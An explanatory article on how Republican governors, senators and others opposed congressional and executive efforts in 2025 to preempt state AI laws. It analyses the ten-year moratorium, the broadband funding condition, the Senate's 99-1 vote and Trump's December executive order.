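# Republican governors against federal preemption of state AI laws, 2025

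## State AI laws and the proposal to suspend them

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop US states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence, and in December President Donald Trump pursued the same goal by executive order. House Republicans made the first attempt in Congress by adding a ten-year ban on enforcement, known as the moratorium, to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that carried much of Trump's domestic program. Democrats and Republican governors objected, including several governors who had signed AI laws. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and sixteen other Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove the ban, and the Senate struck it on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1. Sanders, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah became the best-known Republican critics of blocking state AI laws.

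### Preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate something. Courts sometimes also find that federal law preempts state law implicitly, because a state rule conflicts with a federal one or because federal rules cover the whole field. A federal agency can preempt state law too, but only through a regulation that Congress has authorized it to issue. In each case the power comes from a statute, so a president's order to federal agencies does not by itself cancel a state law.

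Courts can strike down a state law even when Congress has not acted. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and judges have long read into that power an unwritten limit on the states, called the dormant Commerce Clause. It bars states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses or burdening interstate commerce far out of proportion to the local benefit. But courts apply the doctrine one case at a time, and even-handed laws often survive, so stopping all fifty states from enforcing their AI laws at once required an act of Congress.

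When Congress preempts state laws, it usually replaces them with a federal rule. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the ban, Alvarez (2025) distinguishes this from a moratorium, which pauses state authority and need not supply a federal standard. The legal difference is smaller than it sounds, because the moratorium would still have displaced state law through a federal statute, even without a federal standard to replace it.

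### What Republican-led states had enacted

Most AI laws in Republican-led states were narrow. Arkansas enacted three in its 2025 session, and Governor Sanders cited all of them in *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress*, her office's press release for the governors' letter.

Act 927, which began as the Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1876* (2025), determines who owns a generative AI tool's output. The person who gives the tool instructions owns the output, provided it doesn't infringe existing rights. A person who supplies the data to train a model owns the trained model if they acquired the data lawfully and have not signed the rights away. When employees do either as part of their job and under their employer's direction, the employer owns the output or model. Act 159, the Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1071* (2025), extends a 2016 law on the commercial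 use of a person's image to AI-generated pictures, video and voices.

Act 977, a criminal law set out in the Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1877* (2025), covers AI-made sexual images that an ordinary person would take for images of an actual child. It excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. It also protects online services that generate such material during good-faith safety tests of whether a model will produce it.

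Utah had focused on disclosure. Its 2024 Artificial Intelligence Policy Act originally required every licensed professional to disclose the use of generative AI at the start of any consumer interaction. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025) narrowed this requirement. A business must now disclose that a customer is dealing with AI only if the customer clearly asks. Licensed professionals must volunteer it only in "high-risk" interactions, such as those that collect health or financial data or give medical or legal advice. A company is safe from enforcement if its system identifies itself as AI at the outset and throughout the interaction. Otherwise, each violation can cost up to $2,500. A company also cannot avoid liability under Utah's consumer protection statutes by blaming the AI for a misleading statement.

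A second Utah law, HB 452, regulates mental health chatbots. According to *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (Gluck, 2025), these chatbots must disclose that they are not human before a user's first use, after a week's absence, and whenever the user asks. Suppliers may not sell users' health information or choose advertisements based on what users type.

Tennessee's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act of 2024* gives every individual a property right in their voice, including a simulation of it. People can sue anyone who knowingly publishes an unauthorized copy or knowingly distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. The act does not use the words "artificial intelligence," although the music industry wanted protection from AI cloning.

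These laws are modest compared with Colorado's, which would have required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. At the time, Colorado's law was due to take effect in February 2026.

### The case for one national standard

Supporters of the moratorium pointed out that a company that releases an AI model online offers it in all fifty states at once and can be subject to each state's laws. "AI doesn't understand state borders," Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025), arguing that the Constitution gives the federal government the power to regulate interstate commerce. There were about 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*.

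Much of a start-up's compliance cost is fixed. Somebody has to read each statute and build each disclosure or audit, and this work does not cost much less for a company with ten employees than for one with ten thousand. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, called the patchwork "a complete barrier to entry" for firms on thin budgets. The statement appears in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, a collection of endorsements from the Senate Commerce Committee, which Senator Ted Cruz of Texas chairs. Even Alvarez grants that small firms' worries about cost may have some basis, but objects that the largest companies stood to gain at least as much.

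Some supporters considered the ban urgent because of competition with China. On June 6, Chip Pickering, chief executive of the network industry association INCOMPAS (2025), welcomed the Senate's version and called a national AI framework essential to winning the race. They argued that American developers lose time and money complying with fifty sets of state rules, while their Chinese rivals answer to one national government.

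California had laws due to take effect in January 2026 that would require developers to publish information about their training data and mark AI-generated content. Many leading developers have their headquarters in the state, and few companies would want to build one model for Californians and another for everyone else. The cheapest course is often to meet the strictest large state's rules everywhere. California's legislators would then, in effect, write the rules for states like Arkansas and Utah, where nobody elected them. This argument is awkward for conservative defenders of states' rights, because leaving every state free to regulate AI may let one state set the rules for the others.

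Supporters also had a precedent in the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which stopped states from taxing internet access, though that law dealt with one well-defined activity. These arguments all support a single set of national rules, but the moratorium contained no such rules. A supporter could reply that having no rules for a few years would do less harm than having fifty sets, and that Congress would pass national rules in time. That reply depends on Congress acting, which the moratorium did not require.

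### The House text

The House passed its version of the budget bill by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, 2025. Section 43201, reproduced in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), would have barred state and local governments, for ten years from enactment, from enforcing any law or regulation of their own "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee and the ban's chief opponent there, pointed out in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that legislatures could still pass AI laws, but they would have had little reason to.

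The definitions were very broad. An automated decision system was any computational process derived from AI, machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics that issued a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making". Credit scoring fits that description, and a spreadsheet that ranks job applicants might too.

The proposal defined an "artificial intelligence system" to include hardware and utilities that operate even partly using AI. Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments' Ability* argues that this included data centers, partly because the text also protected laws that streamline zoning and permits, which mostly concern buildings. That reading is possible but far from certain, because the definition covers hardware that uses AI to operate, while a data center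 is mainly hardware that runs AI. Still, the National Conference of State Legislatures was worried enough to raise the point with the House committee in May 2025.

One of the two exceptions preserved any provision to the extent that violating it carried a criminal penalty. House Republicans added this exception shortly before the floor vote, according to the IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The exception would have saved Arkansas's Act 977, but not laws that let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue for damages.

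The other exception is easy to misread. Summaries often described it as sparing "generally applicable" laws, meaning laws that do not single out AI; the Reason Foundation's *Congress attempts to standardize AI rules, but legal challenges remain* did so, for example. The actual wording was narrower. To qualify, a law had to meet three conditions together:

- Its primary purpose and effect had to be to remove legal obstacles to AI, ease its deployment, or streamline procedures such as permitting so as to help its adoption.
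- It could impose no substantive requirement on AI, unless federal law imposed the same requirement or a generally applicable law imposed it equally on comparable non-AI systems.
- Any fee or bond had to be reasonable, cost-based and equal for AI and comparable systems.

The phrase "generally applicable" appears only in the second condition. An ordinary consumer protection or civil rights statute is not meant to facilitate AI, so it would have failed the first condition and not qualified for the exception. Its defenders would have had to argue that it did not "regulate" AI, which is plausible for a general fraud law but much less so for a law about automated hiring.

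Utah's disclosure rules and its chatbot law clearly fell within the ban, since both single out AI and rely on civil fines. Act 159 also names AI, so the ban probably covered it too. It is less clear whether the ban covered the ELVIS Act. Cantwell listed it among laws that specifically mention AI, but it does not. *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (Bullock, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, uses the act as an example of a question that experts cannot settle: whether a law with neutral wording counts as generally applicable when legislators clearly passed it because of AI. Act 927 allocates ownership and requires nothing of developers, so a court might well have let it stand.

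### The broadband condition

The House text, a plain ban on enforcing state AI laws, was an obvious target for a procedural challenge in the Senate. Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can challenge a provision in such a bill that has no direct bearing on spending or revenue, and overriding a successful challenge takes sixty votes.

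On June 5, 2025, Cruz's committee released a version tied to funding from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, a federal fund of about $42.5 billion that gives states grants for internet access. According to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025), the new text added $500 million for AI infrastructure and made a pause in state AI regulation a condition of eligibility. It also dropped the exception for criminal laws, according to Alvarez, which put at risk Arkansas's Act 977 and a similar Utah law on AI-made images of child abuse.

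Cruz and Cantwell then spent most of June arguing over how much money was at stake. The federal government had already obligated, or formally committed, the original BEAD fund to states, but states still needed approval before spending the money on construction. The Senate text let the Commerce Department "deobligate", or take back, the grants of a state that broke the moratorium. Cruz revised the language, and by June 25 he was presenting it as a voluntary "temporary pause". Another draft followed on June 27, and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, accepted the provision that day.

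By then the two sides were closer than the figures of $500 million and $42.5 billion suggest. Neenan (2025) reported on June 30, in *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*, that Cruz's office held that no state had to take the new money. But the office accepted that a state that took some could also lose its existing grant. An even split among fifty states would give each $10 million of the new money and roughly $850 million of the existing money.

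Whether a state could safely refuse the new funds remained in dispute. Cantwell argued that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could withhold approval of a state's broadband plan until the state accepted them. Bullock and Arnold (2025) also warned in *The AI Moratorium* that if Commerce took back a state's old grant for some other reason, such as poor performance, the state could recover the money only on the moratorium's terms. The Center for American Progress (2025) accepted that the June 27 draft had fixed nearly all the BEAD problems it had found. But Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, still thought a court would most likely read the text as applying to the whole fund.

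They also doubted that losing money was the only penalty. The text flatly forbade participating states from enforcing AI laws, and courts have let private companies sue under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act. An AI company could therefore have gone to court to block a state law, or raised the moratorium as a defense, whatever the Commerce Department did.

### The five-year compromise

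Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect the ELVIS Act and child safety laws. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on an amendment that cut the pause to five years. It listed kinds of state law that could survive, including laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. These laws could survive only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

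In *The AI Moratorium*, published that same evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded that the amendment probably failed to protect the laws Blackburn had in mind. AI companies bear almost all the cost of complying with the ELVIS Act, which is close to what "disproportionate" means. At the least, companies would have had grounds to sue.

In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, Cantwell also argued that the amendment would block state robocall laws, such as an Arkansas law from 1981. She said these laws are not generally applicable because they treat automatic dialers differently from human callers.

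Blackburn soon abandoned the deal. Early on July 1 she and Cantwell sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium from the bill altogether.

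## The governors' campaign against the moratorium, June and July 2025

Governor Sanders published *America Can't Wait 10 Years to Regulate AI* in the Washington Post on June 26, 2025, while the Senate was still revising its version of the moratorium. She praised the rest of the budget bill and asked senators to remove the moratorium. Sanders, who had been President Trump's press secretary during his first term, described the provision as something Congress had added to his bill, which let her oppose it without opposing him.

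The next day, seventeen Republican governors (2025) made the same case in a letter to Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson. Some passages match Sanders's article almost word for word. Sanders is one of the seventeen, although some reports counted seventeen governors besides her. The signatories led seven Southern states (Alabama, Arkansas, Georgia, Louisiana, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Tennessee), five Midwestern states (Iowa, Missouri, Nebraska, North Dakota and South Dakota) and five Western states (Alaska, Idaho, Montana, Utah and Wyoming). They included the governors of Thune's and Johnson's home states, Larry Rhoden of South Dakota and Jeff Landry of Louisiana.

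The governors wrote as if Congress were about to ban enforcement outright. The House text would have done that, but the Senate's no longer did. Earlier that day the Senate parliamentarian had accepted the provision on the understanding that its conditions applied only to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill*. Whether a state could safely turn down that money was still in dispute. Cantwell's staff on the Senate Commerce Committee argued in a memo that the text would freeze $317 million in broadband money for Utah alone. That gave governors a financial reason to object, but neither the letter nor Sanders's article mentions broadband.

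### The governors who did not sign

Republicans held 27 governorships at the time, so ten governors did not sign:

- Ron DeSantis of Florida
- Mike Braun of Indiana
- Tate Reeves of Mississippi
- Joe Lombardo of Nevada
- Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire
- Mike DeWine of Ohio
- Greg Abbott of Texas
- Phil Scott of Vermont
- Glenn Youngkin of Virginia
- Patrick Morrisey of West Virginia

Little is known about their reasons, and a missing signature is weak evidence that a governor supported the moratorium. Abbott had just signed a broad AI law that would probably have put Texas's share of the new money at risk, according to The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025). Signing the letter would also have meant publicly opposing Cruz, a fellow Texas Republican, which may have influenced Abbott, but that is only a guess.

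DeSantis separately complained at a June press conference that the provision would hinder states' ability to regulate AI (Green, *DeSantis opposes proposed AI restrictions in new Senate bill*). He had also signed a Florida bill against sexual deepfakes.

On June 30, though, DeSantis vetoed a bill that would have required Florida's commerce department to study how AI and automation were affecting jobs. Only one legislator had voted against it. In his veto letter, quoted in Turner's *Taking Issue with 'Tech Overlords'*, DeSantis argued that such a report "would likely be obsolete by the time it was actually published". The bill's sponsor, Democratic Representative Leonard Spencer, replied that the bill was meant to improve understanding of AI, not to regulate it.

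In July DeSantis promised that Florida would develop "a coherent approach" to AI, but gave few details. "We can't just turn the reins over to a bunch of tech overlords," he told an audience in Jacksonville. At this stage he was defending Florida's right to regulate AI more than any particular set of rules.

### The letter's arguments

The governors asked Congress to let states act as "laboratories of democracy", where one state can try a policy and others can copy it or avoid its mistakes. Utah's legislature, for example, narrowed its AI disclosure law after about a year. Cruz answered in a one-page summary, covered in MLex's *US Senator Cruz issues latest text of budget bill* (2025), that no single state should set AI rules for the whole country.

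Cruz's point is strong against some state laws. A state's law is only an experiment if other states can stay out of it. A California rule for model developers may in practice apply everywhere, unlike Arkansas's rule on who owns an AI-generated picture. The governors named only modest laws from Arkansas and Utah, but granting their request would also have protected California's and Colorado's laws.

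Some supporters of the moratorium accepted that state experiments were useful. The National Retail Federation, in a statement collected by the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote that there was "much to learn from the states already regulating AI". But it wanted to pause enforcement of those laws, which would have made it much harder to learn from their effects.

The governors also warned that people would be at risk while states waited for "as-yet-unwritten regulations" from Congress. Sanders predicted that industry lobbying would paralyze Congress, and pointed to how slowly it had acted to protect children on social media. Amy Bos, a supporter of the moratorium from the technology industry group NetChoice, argued in Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium* that a pause would give Congress room to write clear national rules.

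Both sides could cite Congress's record. In May Trump had signed a bill, championed by Cruz, that made it a federal crime to share nude images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and required online platforms to take them down. So Congress could act on AI, and on a subject close to the one Sanders cared about most. But it had not passed a general online privacy law or the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people's voices and likenesses nationally.

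A moratorium might also have made Congress slower to pass federal AI rules. Companies wanted relief from conflicting state laws, and the moratorium would have given it to them without federal rules in exchange, so they would have had less reason to help pass any.

The complaint about process was that Congress was "burying" the provision without "a thoughtful public debate". Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Trump’s ‘big, beautiful’ bill could block states from regulating AI*, reported that House Republicans had surprised people who follow the technology industry when they added the provision to the bill in May. The House bill ran to more than a thousand pages, most of them unrelated to AI.

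Supporters could answer that the idea was not new. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had proposed a moratorium in 2024, and Cruz had raised it at a Senate hearing in May. By the end of June, people had also been arguing about it publicly for weeks. Still, Congress had not considered the ban as a separate bill, which members could vote on without also voting on taxes and the border. The governors overstated the provision's reach when they wrote that it would stop states from regulating AI "in any way", since even the House version had exceptions.

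On China, the governors endorsed Trump's goal of American dominance in AI but refused to sacrifice "the health, safety, and prosperity" of Americans for it. They pointed to state laws that bar Chinese-affiliated companies from owning farmland or property near military bases. Those laws may show that the governors were tough on China, but they don't address the moratorium supporters' argument about speed. "A fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down," Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a group aligned with the technology industry, told The Texas Tribune.

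A better reply would have been that requiring a company to disclose, when a customer asks, that they are talking to a chatbot costs the company very little, and that nobody has shown such rules help China. That reply works for Utah and Arkansas, but less well for Colorado's broader law.

### Would Arkansas have lost its ban on AI child pornography?

Sanders's most serious charge was that the moratorium would leave Arkansas "unable to ban AI child pornography" for ten years. She repeated the point to Adams in *Sarah Sanders Joins Conservative Critics of AI Provision in GOP Budget Bill* (2025).

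She was wrong under the House text, because its exception for criminal penalties would have protected Act 977, the Arkansas law in question. The act amends criminal offenses, one of which is a Class B felony. Even Cantwell accepted that the moratorium would not block criminal penalties for AI-generated deepfakes.

Sanders had a better case against the Senate text of June 5, which left out the criminal exception. The remaining exception, for laws that make AI easier to deploy, did not cover Act 977. Arkansas would have had to argue that the act does not regulate AI systems. That is a good argument, because the act punishes people for making, sharing or possessing certain images and treats an AI image much like a photograph.

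*Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025) is a paper for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbied against the moratorium. It similarly suggests that a court might decide that a Wisconsin law on AI in political advertisements regulates what AI produces, not the AI itself. But Act 977 defines "computer generated" by reference to AI, so a defendant could at least have challenged the act.

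Two further facts weaken Sanders's claim. Arkansas law already covered computer-generated images that depict a child, and Act 977 mainly added AI images that merely look like a real child. By late June, Cruz's committee was also insisting that the program was optional and would not affect technology-neutral laws against child sexual abuse material. Even on the reading least favorable to Cruz, Arkansas would have lost only part of its ban, and only if a court had agreed that the act regulated AI.

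Act 159, on AI copies of a person's image or voice, was more vulnerable to the moratorium because it names AI and carries no criminal penalty. Its defenders could have argued that it only updates a general law from 2016. Haykel makes this point about Tennessee's ELVIS Act, and concludes that it is uncertain whether a court would consider the new amendment alone or the whole statute.

The practical loss might have been small, at least for pictures, because the 2016 law already defined a likeness as a reproduction made "by any means other than a photograph". Act 159 added AI as an example of those means, and its definition of a voice, which includes simulations, was new.

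Act 927 would probably have survived, because it only allocates ownership. It contains no criminal penalty and applies only to AI, so neither the criminal exception nor an exception for general laws would have helped it. The risk was that a court could have read the words "otherwise regulating" broadly.

The table gives the likely result for each law, assuming for the two Senate versions that Arkansas was bound by the funding condition.

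| Arkansas law | House text, May 22 | Senate text, June 5 | Blackburn-Cruz compromise, June 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 977, AI images of child sexual abuse | Enforceable | Probably enforceable, but open to challenge | Probably enforceable |
| Act 159, AI copies of image and voice | Probably suspended | Probably suspended | Uncertain, because of the burden test |
| Act 927, ownership of AI output | Probably enforceable | Probably enforceable | Probably enforceable |

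After the Senate vote, the Arkansas Governor's Office announced in *Following Calls from Sanders, AI Regulatory Moratorium Removed* that all three laws could now go into effect. But only Act 159 had been at serious risk of suspension.

### The Republican split in Congress

Cruz led the effort to pass the moratorium in the Senate, and House leaders had already passed their version. The White House also supported it. Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed the pause, and it was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

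Republican opposition had formed well before the governors wrote. By June 6 Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was planning an amendment with Democrats to remove the provision, Roll Call reported. On June 25 Blackburn sent Thune a letter opposing it, which Hawley also signed. Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin also firmly opposed it, and John Cornyn of Texas worried about its effect on his state's new law.

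In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said she would not vote for the budget bill if it took away states' power to regulate AI. Members of the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, also objected. The House had passed the bill in May by a single vote, so House leaders could not easily ignore these objections.

Blackburn's agreement with Cruz on June 29 briefly seemed to offer a way to resolve the dispute. According to Cruz, Trump called it "a terrific agreement". But Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that Blackburn withdrew in less than 24 hours. In her floor speech on July 1, Blackburn listed the privacy and AI bills that Congress had failed to pass and said that states had passed such laws, which was very close to what the governors had argued four days earlier.

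The Senate then voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn and Cantwell's amendment. The only vote against came from Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the budget bill as a whole. Trump signed the bill, without the moratorium, on July 4.

The 99–1 count exaggerates how unpopular the moratorium was among Republican senators. Axios (2025) reported that Cruz had offered to accept the amendment by voice vote, which would have left no individual record, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. By then the moratorium had clearly lost and its supporters had little to gain from voting to keep it, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

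### How much the governors contributed

The governors joined the campaign late. Forty state attorneys general had written to Congress in May, and 260 state legislators from both parties followed in early June. Organizations as different as the conservative Heritage Foundation and RAINN, a national network against sexual violence, had also raised concerns, according to The 19th (2025). Sanders acknowledged in her article that Hawley and Blackburn had already begun the fight, and she asked other senators to join it.

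Opponents may have had enough votes before the letter. Removing the provision took a simple majority, so if all 47 Democrats voted for removal, the Republicans Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Johnson would have been enough to pass it. Most Democrats were expected to vote for removal, but it was not certain that all would.

When Blackburn made her deal with Cruz, the same count fell to 50, one short of a majority. The governors could have had the most influence at that point, because the views of other Republicans mattered a great deal. Of the 53 Republican senators, 32 represented states whose governors had signed the letter. Unlike the Democrats, these governors were hard to dismiss as enemies of Trump or his bill. But no senator is known to have changed position because of them, and Susan Collins of Maine, who co-sponsored the amendment to remove the moratorium, came from a state with a Democratic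 governor.

Other conservatives were pressing senators at the same time. The activist Mike Davis urged listeners on Steve Bannon's podcast to call their senators. He also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral. The Associated Press describes the governors as part of a broad conservative campaign that wore down support for a measure that had seemed likely to pass. Thierer, who wanted the moratorium to succeed, thought Republican hostility to large technology companies mattered most. In R Street Institute's *How a GOP rift doomed a ban on state AI laws*, he called it "the differentiating factor".

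Cruz blamed China, California Governor Gavin Newsom and left-wing groups, among others, but did not mention the Republican governors, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. The omission is poor evidence that the governors were unimportant, because Cruz had good reason not to blame his own party.

The evidence suggests that the governors made it easier for Republican senators to abandon the moratorium, but that the moratorium could well have failed without them. Blackburn's change of mind had a more direct effect, since it ended the compromise that might have saved a five-year version. In her statement after the vote, Sanders gave "a special thank you" to Blackburn for getting the moratorium removed.

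## The defense bill and the executive order, November and December 2025

The White House still wanted to block state AI laws after the Senate vote of July 1. Later that month the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan, which proposed taking broadband money away from states with "burdensome" AI laws. In November House Republican leaders began looking for another bill that could carry a ban on these laws. On November 17 House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana told Punchbowl News that they were considering the defense bill, according to StateScoop's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

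### The defense bill

Congressional leaders often attach unrelated measures to the defense bill because Congress passes one every year. The Byrd rule doesn't apply to this bill, so Scalise didn't need to disguise a ban as a spending measure. But supporters would need sixty votes to end debate in the Senate, which meant winning over some Democrats. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a Democrat, called the idea "a poison pill" and promised to block it.

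Bussey (2025) reported in *Trump calls for federal AI standards, end to state 'patchwork' regulations* that Scalise wanted to prevent "regulatory chaos". On November 18 Trump backed him on social media, asking for "one Federal Standard" in the defense bill or a separate bill. He warned that China would otherwise catch up and accused some states of trying to build diversity ideology into AI models.

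A draft executive order leaked on November 19 would have created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and tied leftover broadband money to those laws. This gave Trump a second route if Congress refused. By December 1, House leaders were pursuing the ban at Trump's request, but congressional leaders would not let it stop the defense bill from passing, according to Everett (2025), in *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress*.

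Republican leaders did not release the text of their proposal, so outsiders could not tell whether it included any federal rules or was another ban on state laws without them. State attorneys general still wrote to Congress to oppose it, and more than 270 state legislators also opposed it, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). Twelve Republican legislators in Utah signed a letter warning that preemption could nullify laws protecting young people and the elderly online.

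On December 2, Scalise gave up on putting the moratorium in the defense bill. He told reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025), though he was still looking for other places. The text that Congress published on December 7 contained no moratorium. The next morning, according to StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill*, Trump promised a "ONE RULE" executive order, saying that no company could be expected to get "50 Approvals" every time it wanted to do something. That was an exaggeration, since the Arkansas, Utah and Tennessee laws that Republican governors had been defending don't require a company to get approval for anything.

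### What DeSantis, Cox and Sanders wanted

DeSantis made the broadest case against preemption. Within hours of Trump's post on November 18, he wrote that taking away states' power over AI would be "a subsidy to Big Tech". He argued that it would stop states from acting against online censorship of political speech, products that prey on children, intellectual property violations, and data centers' demands on power and water. He used "subsidy" loosely, since a ban on state rules would not pay companies anything, though it would spare them the cost of complying.

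On December 15, DeSantis held a roundtable in Jupiter, Florida, with parents who said that AI chatbots had harmed their children. One was Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after talking with a companion chatbot, a type of AI system built for ongoing, emotionally personal conversations. At the event, DeSantis responded to the argument that Congress had to stop California from imposing "woke" rules on everyone. He said he didn't want such rules either, "but that's not a reason to take away Florida's rights". He added that technology companies did not need California to make them woke, Orlando Weekly reported.

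This argument works well against a blanket ban, which would have suspended Florida's laws to block California's. It is weaker against a narrow federal law that targets state rules whose effects companies cannot confine to one state, because Florida might benefit from such a law.

Cox distinguished between developing AI and selling it to the public. At a Utah summit on December 2, he told technology executives that government should not tell them how to build AI. But if they used it to give his child "a sexualized chat bot", he said, "it's the government's business". Cabrera (2025) reported in *‘States must act’* that Cox would have preferred a federal law but thought states had to act while Congress could not. Cox also announced a "pro-AI initiative" that day, and Utah planned to spend $10 million to prepare workers for AI and related industries.

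His distinction would give supporters of a national standard much of what they wanted, because it keeps states from regulating how models are trained. But it is harder to apply than it sounds, because a company might have to retrain a model to stop it from having sexual conversations with minors, and a rule about the product would then also be a rule about development. Still, the company could choose its own method, as companies can under much of product safety law.

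Before Trump signed his order, Cox called for an alternative one "focused on human flourishing" that would protect children and strengthen American competitiveness. Populist Trump supporters had pitched two drafts of an alternative order to the White House that week, and Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* describes the one Cox wanted as "MAGA-backed". Cox was therefore willing to accept an executive order with the right contents, while DeSantis denied that any executive order could block the states.

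The Washington Stand, a conservative outlet, reported that Sanders also opposed the defense-bill measure, but her fullest argument was still the one she had made in June. Axios named DeSantis and Cox, but not Sanders, in its report on Republican governors who were pressing ahead despite the order. Her omission is weak evidence that she had changed her mind, since Arkansas had already passed its main AI laws that year.

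The other Republican governors' positions are unclear. They are not known to have sent a second joint letter, and Axios reported only that some of them thought the White House's approach was too broad. Trump claimed "great Republican support" for the order, but no Republican governor appears to have campaigned prominently for it. The seventeen who signed the June letter had opposed only a provision they could blame on Congress, and some may have been reluctant to oppose Trump himself.

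### The Republican split over the order

Trump signed the order on December 11 with Cruz and Commerce Secretary Lutnick beside him. David Sacks, his adviser on AI, had pushed for it. Cruz and Scalise had spent much of the year seeking the same result through Congress.

Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a large populist following, opposed preemption but blamed Sacks rather than Trump. He told Axios for *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* that Sacks had "face-planted twice" in Congress and now "completely misleads the President on preemption". Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene had argued against the defense-bill measure on principle, writing that "Federalism must be preserved". Their objections overlapped with those of DeSantis and Cox, but Bannon mostly attacked the technology industry's influence over Trump, and Greene's argument would apply to any subject.

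Senator Blackburn, who had ended the moratorium in July, offered to work with Trump on the federal law that the order called for. Her offer was partly consistent with her complaint in July that Congress had passed no protections of its own. But the order also directed the Justice Department to start suing states before any such law existed, which is close to the sequence she had objected to.

### The order, section by section

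Section 2 of the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), makes it federal policy to sustain American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Sections 3 to 8 set out how federal officials are to pursue that policy.

Section 3 gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with this policy. The suggested grounds are that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. The Justice Department had created the task force by January 9, 2026, according to a CBS News report cited by the law firm Baker Botts.

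On April 24 the Justice Department moved to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, the only state law mentioned in the order. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

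But the department's complaint did not mention the law's effects on other states, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, and the department's press statement did not mention the task force. The case therefore did little to test the interstate commerce theory that the order lists first. Colorado had revised the law by July (Arnold & Porter, 2026). A second Justice Department task force, announced in November 2026, has a different purpose, which is to coordinate enforcement against the misuse of AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

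Under section 4, the Commerce Department had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to include laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. Commerce missed the deadline, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), and is not known to have published a list by December 2026.

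Section 5 required Commerce to issue a notice, also by March 11, making states with listed laws ineligible for "non-deployment" funds from the BEAD program, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". These funds, about $21 billion, are what remains after states have paid to build networks. The sum is so large because the administration had told states to favor the cheapest technology over fiber. Other agencies had to consider whether they could attach similar conditions to their own discretionary grants. A state that already had an objectionable law might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while it received the money.

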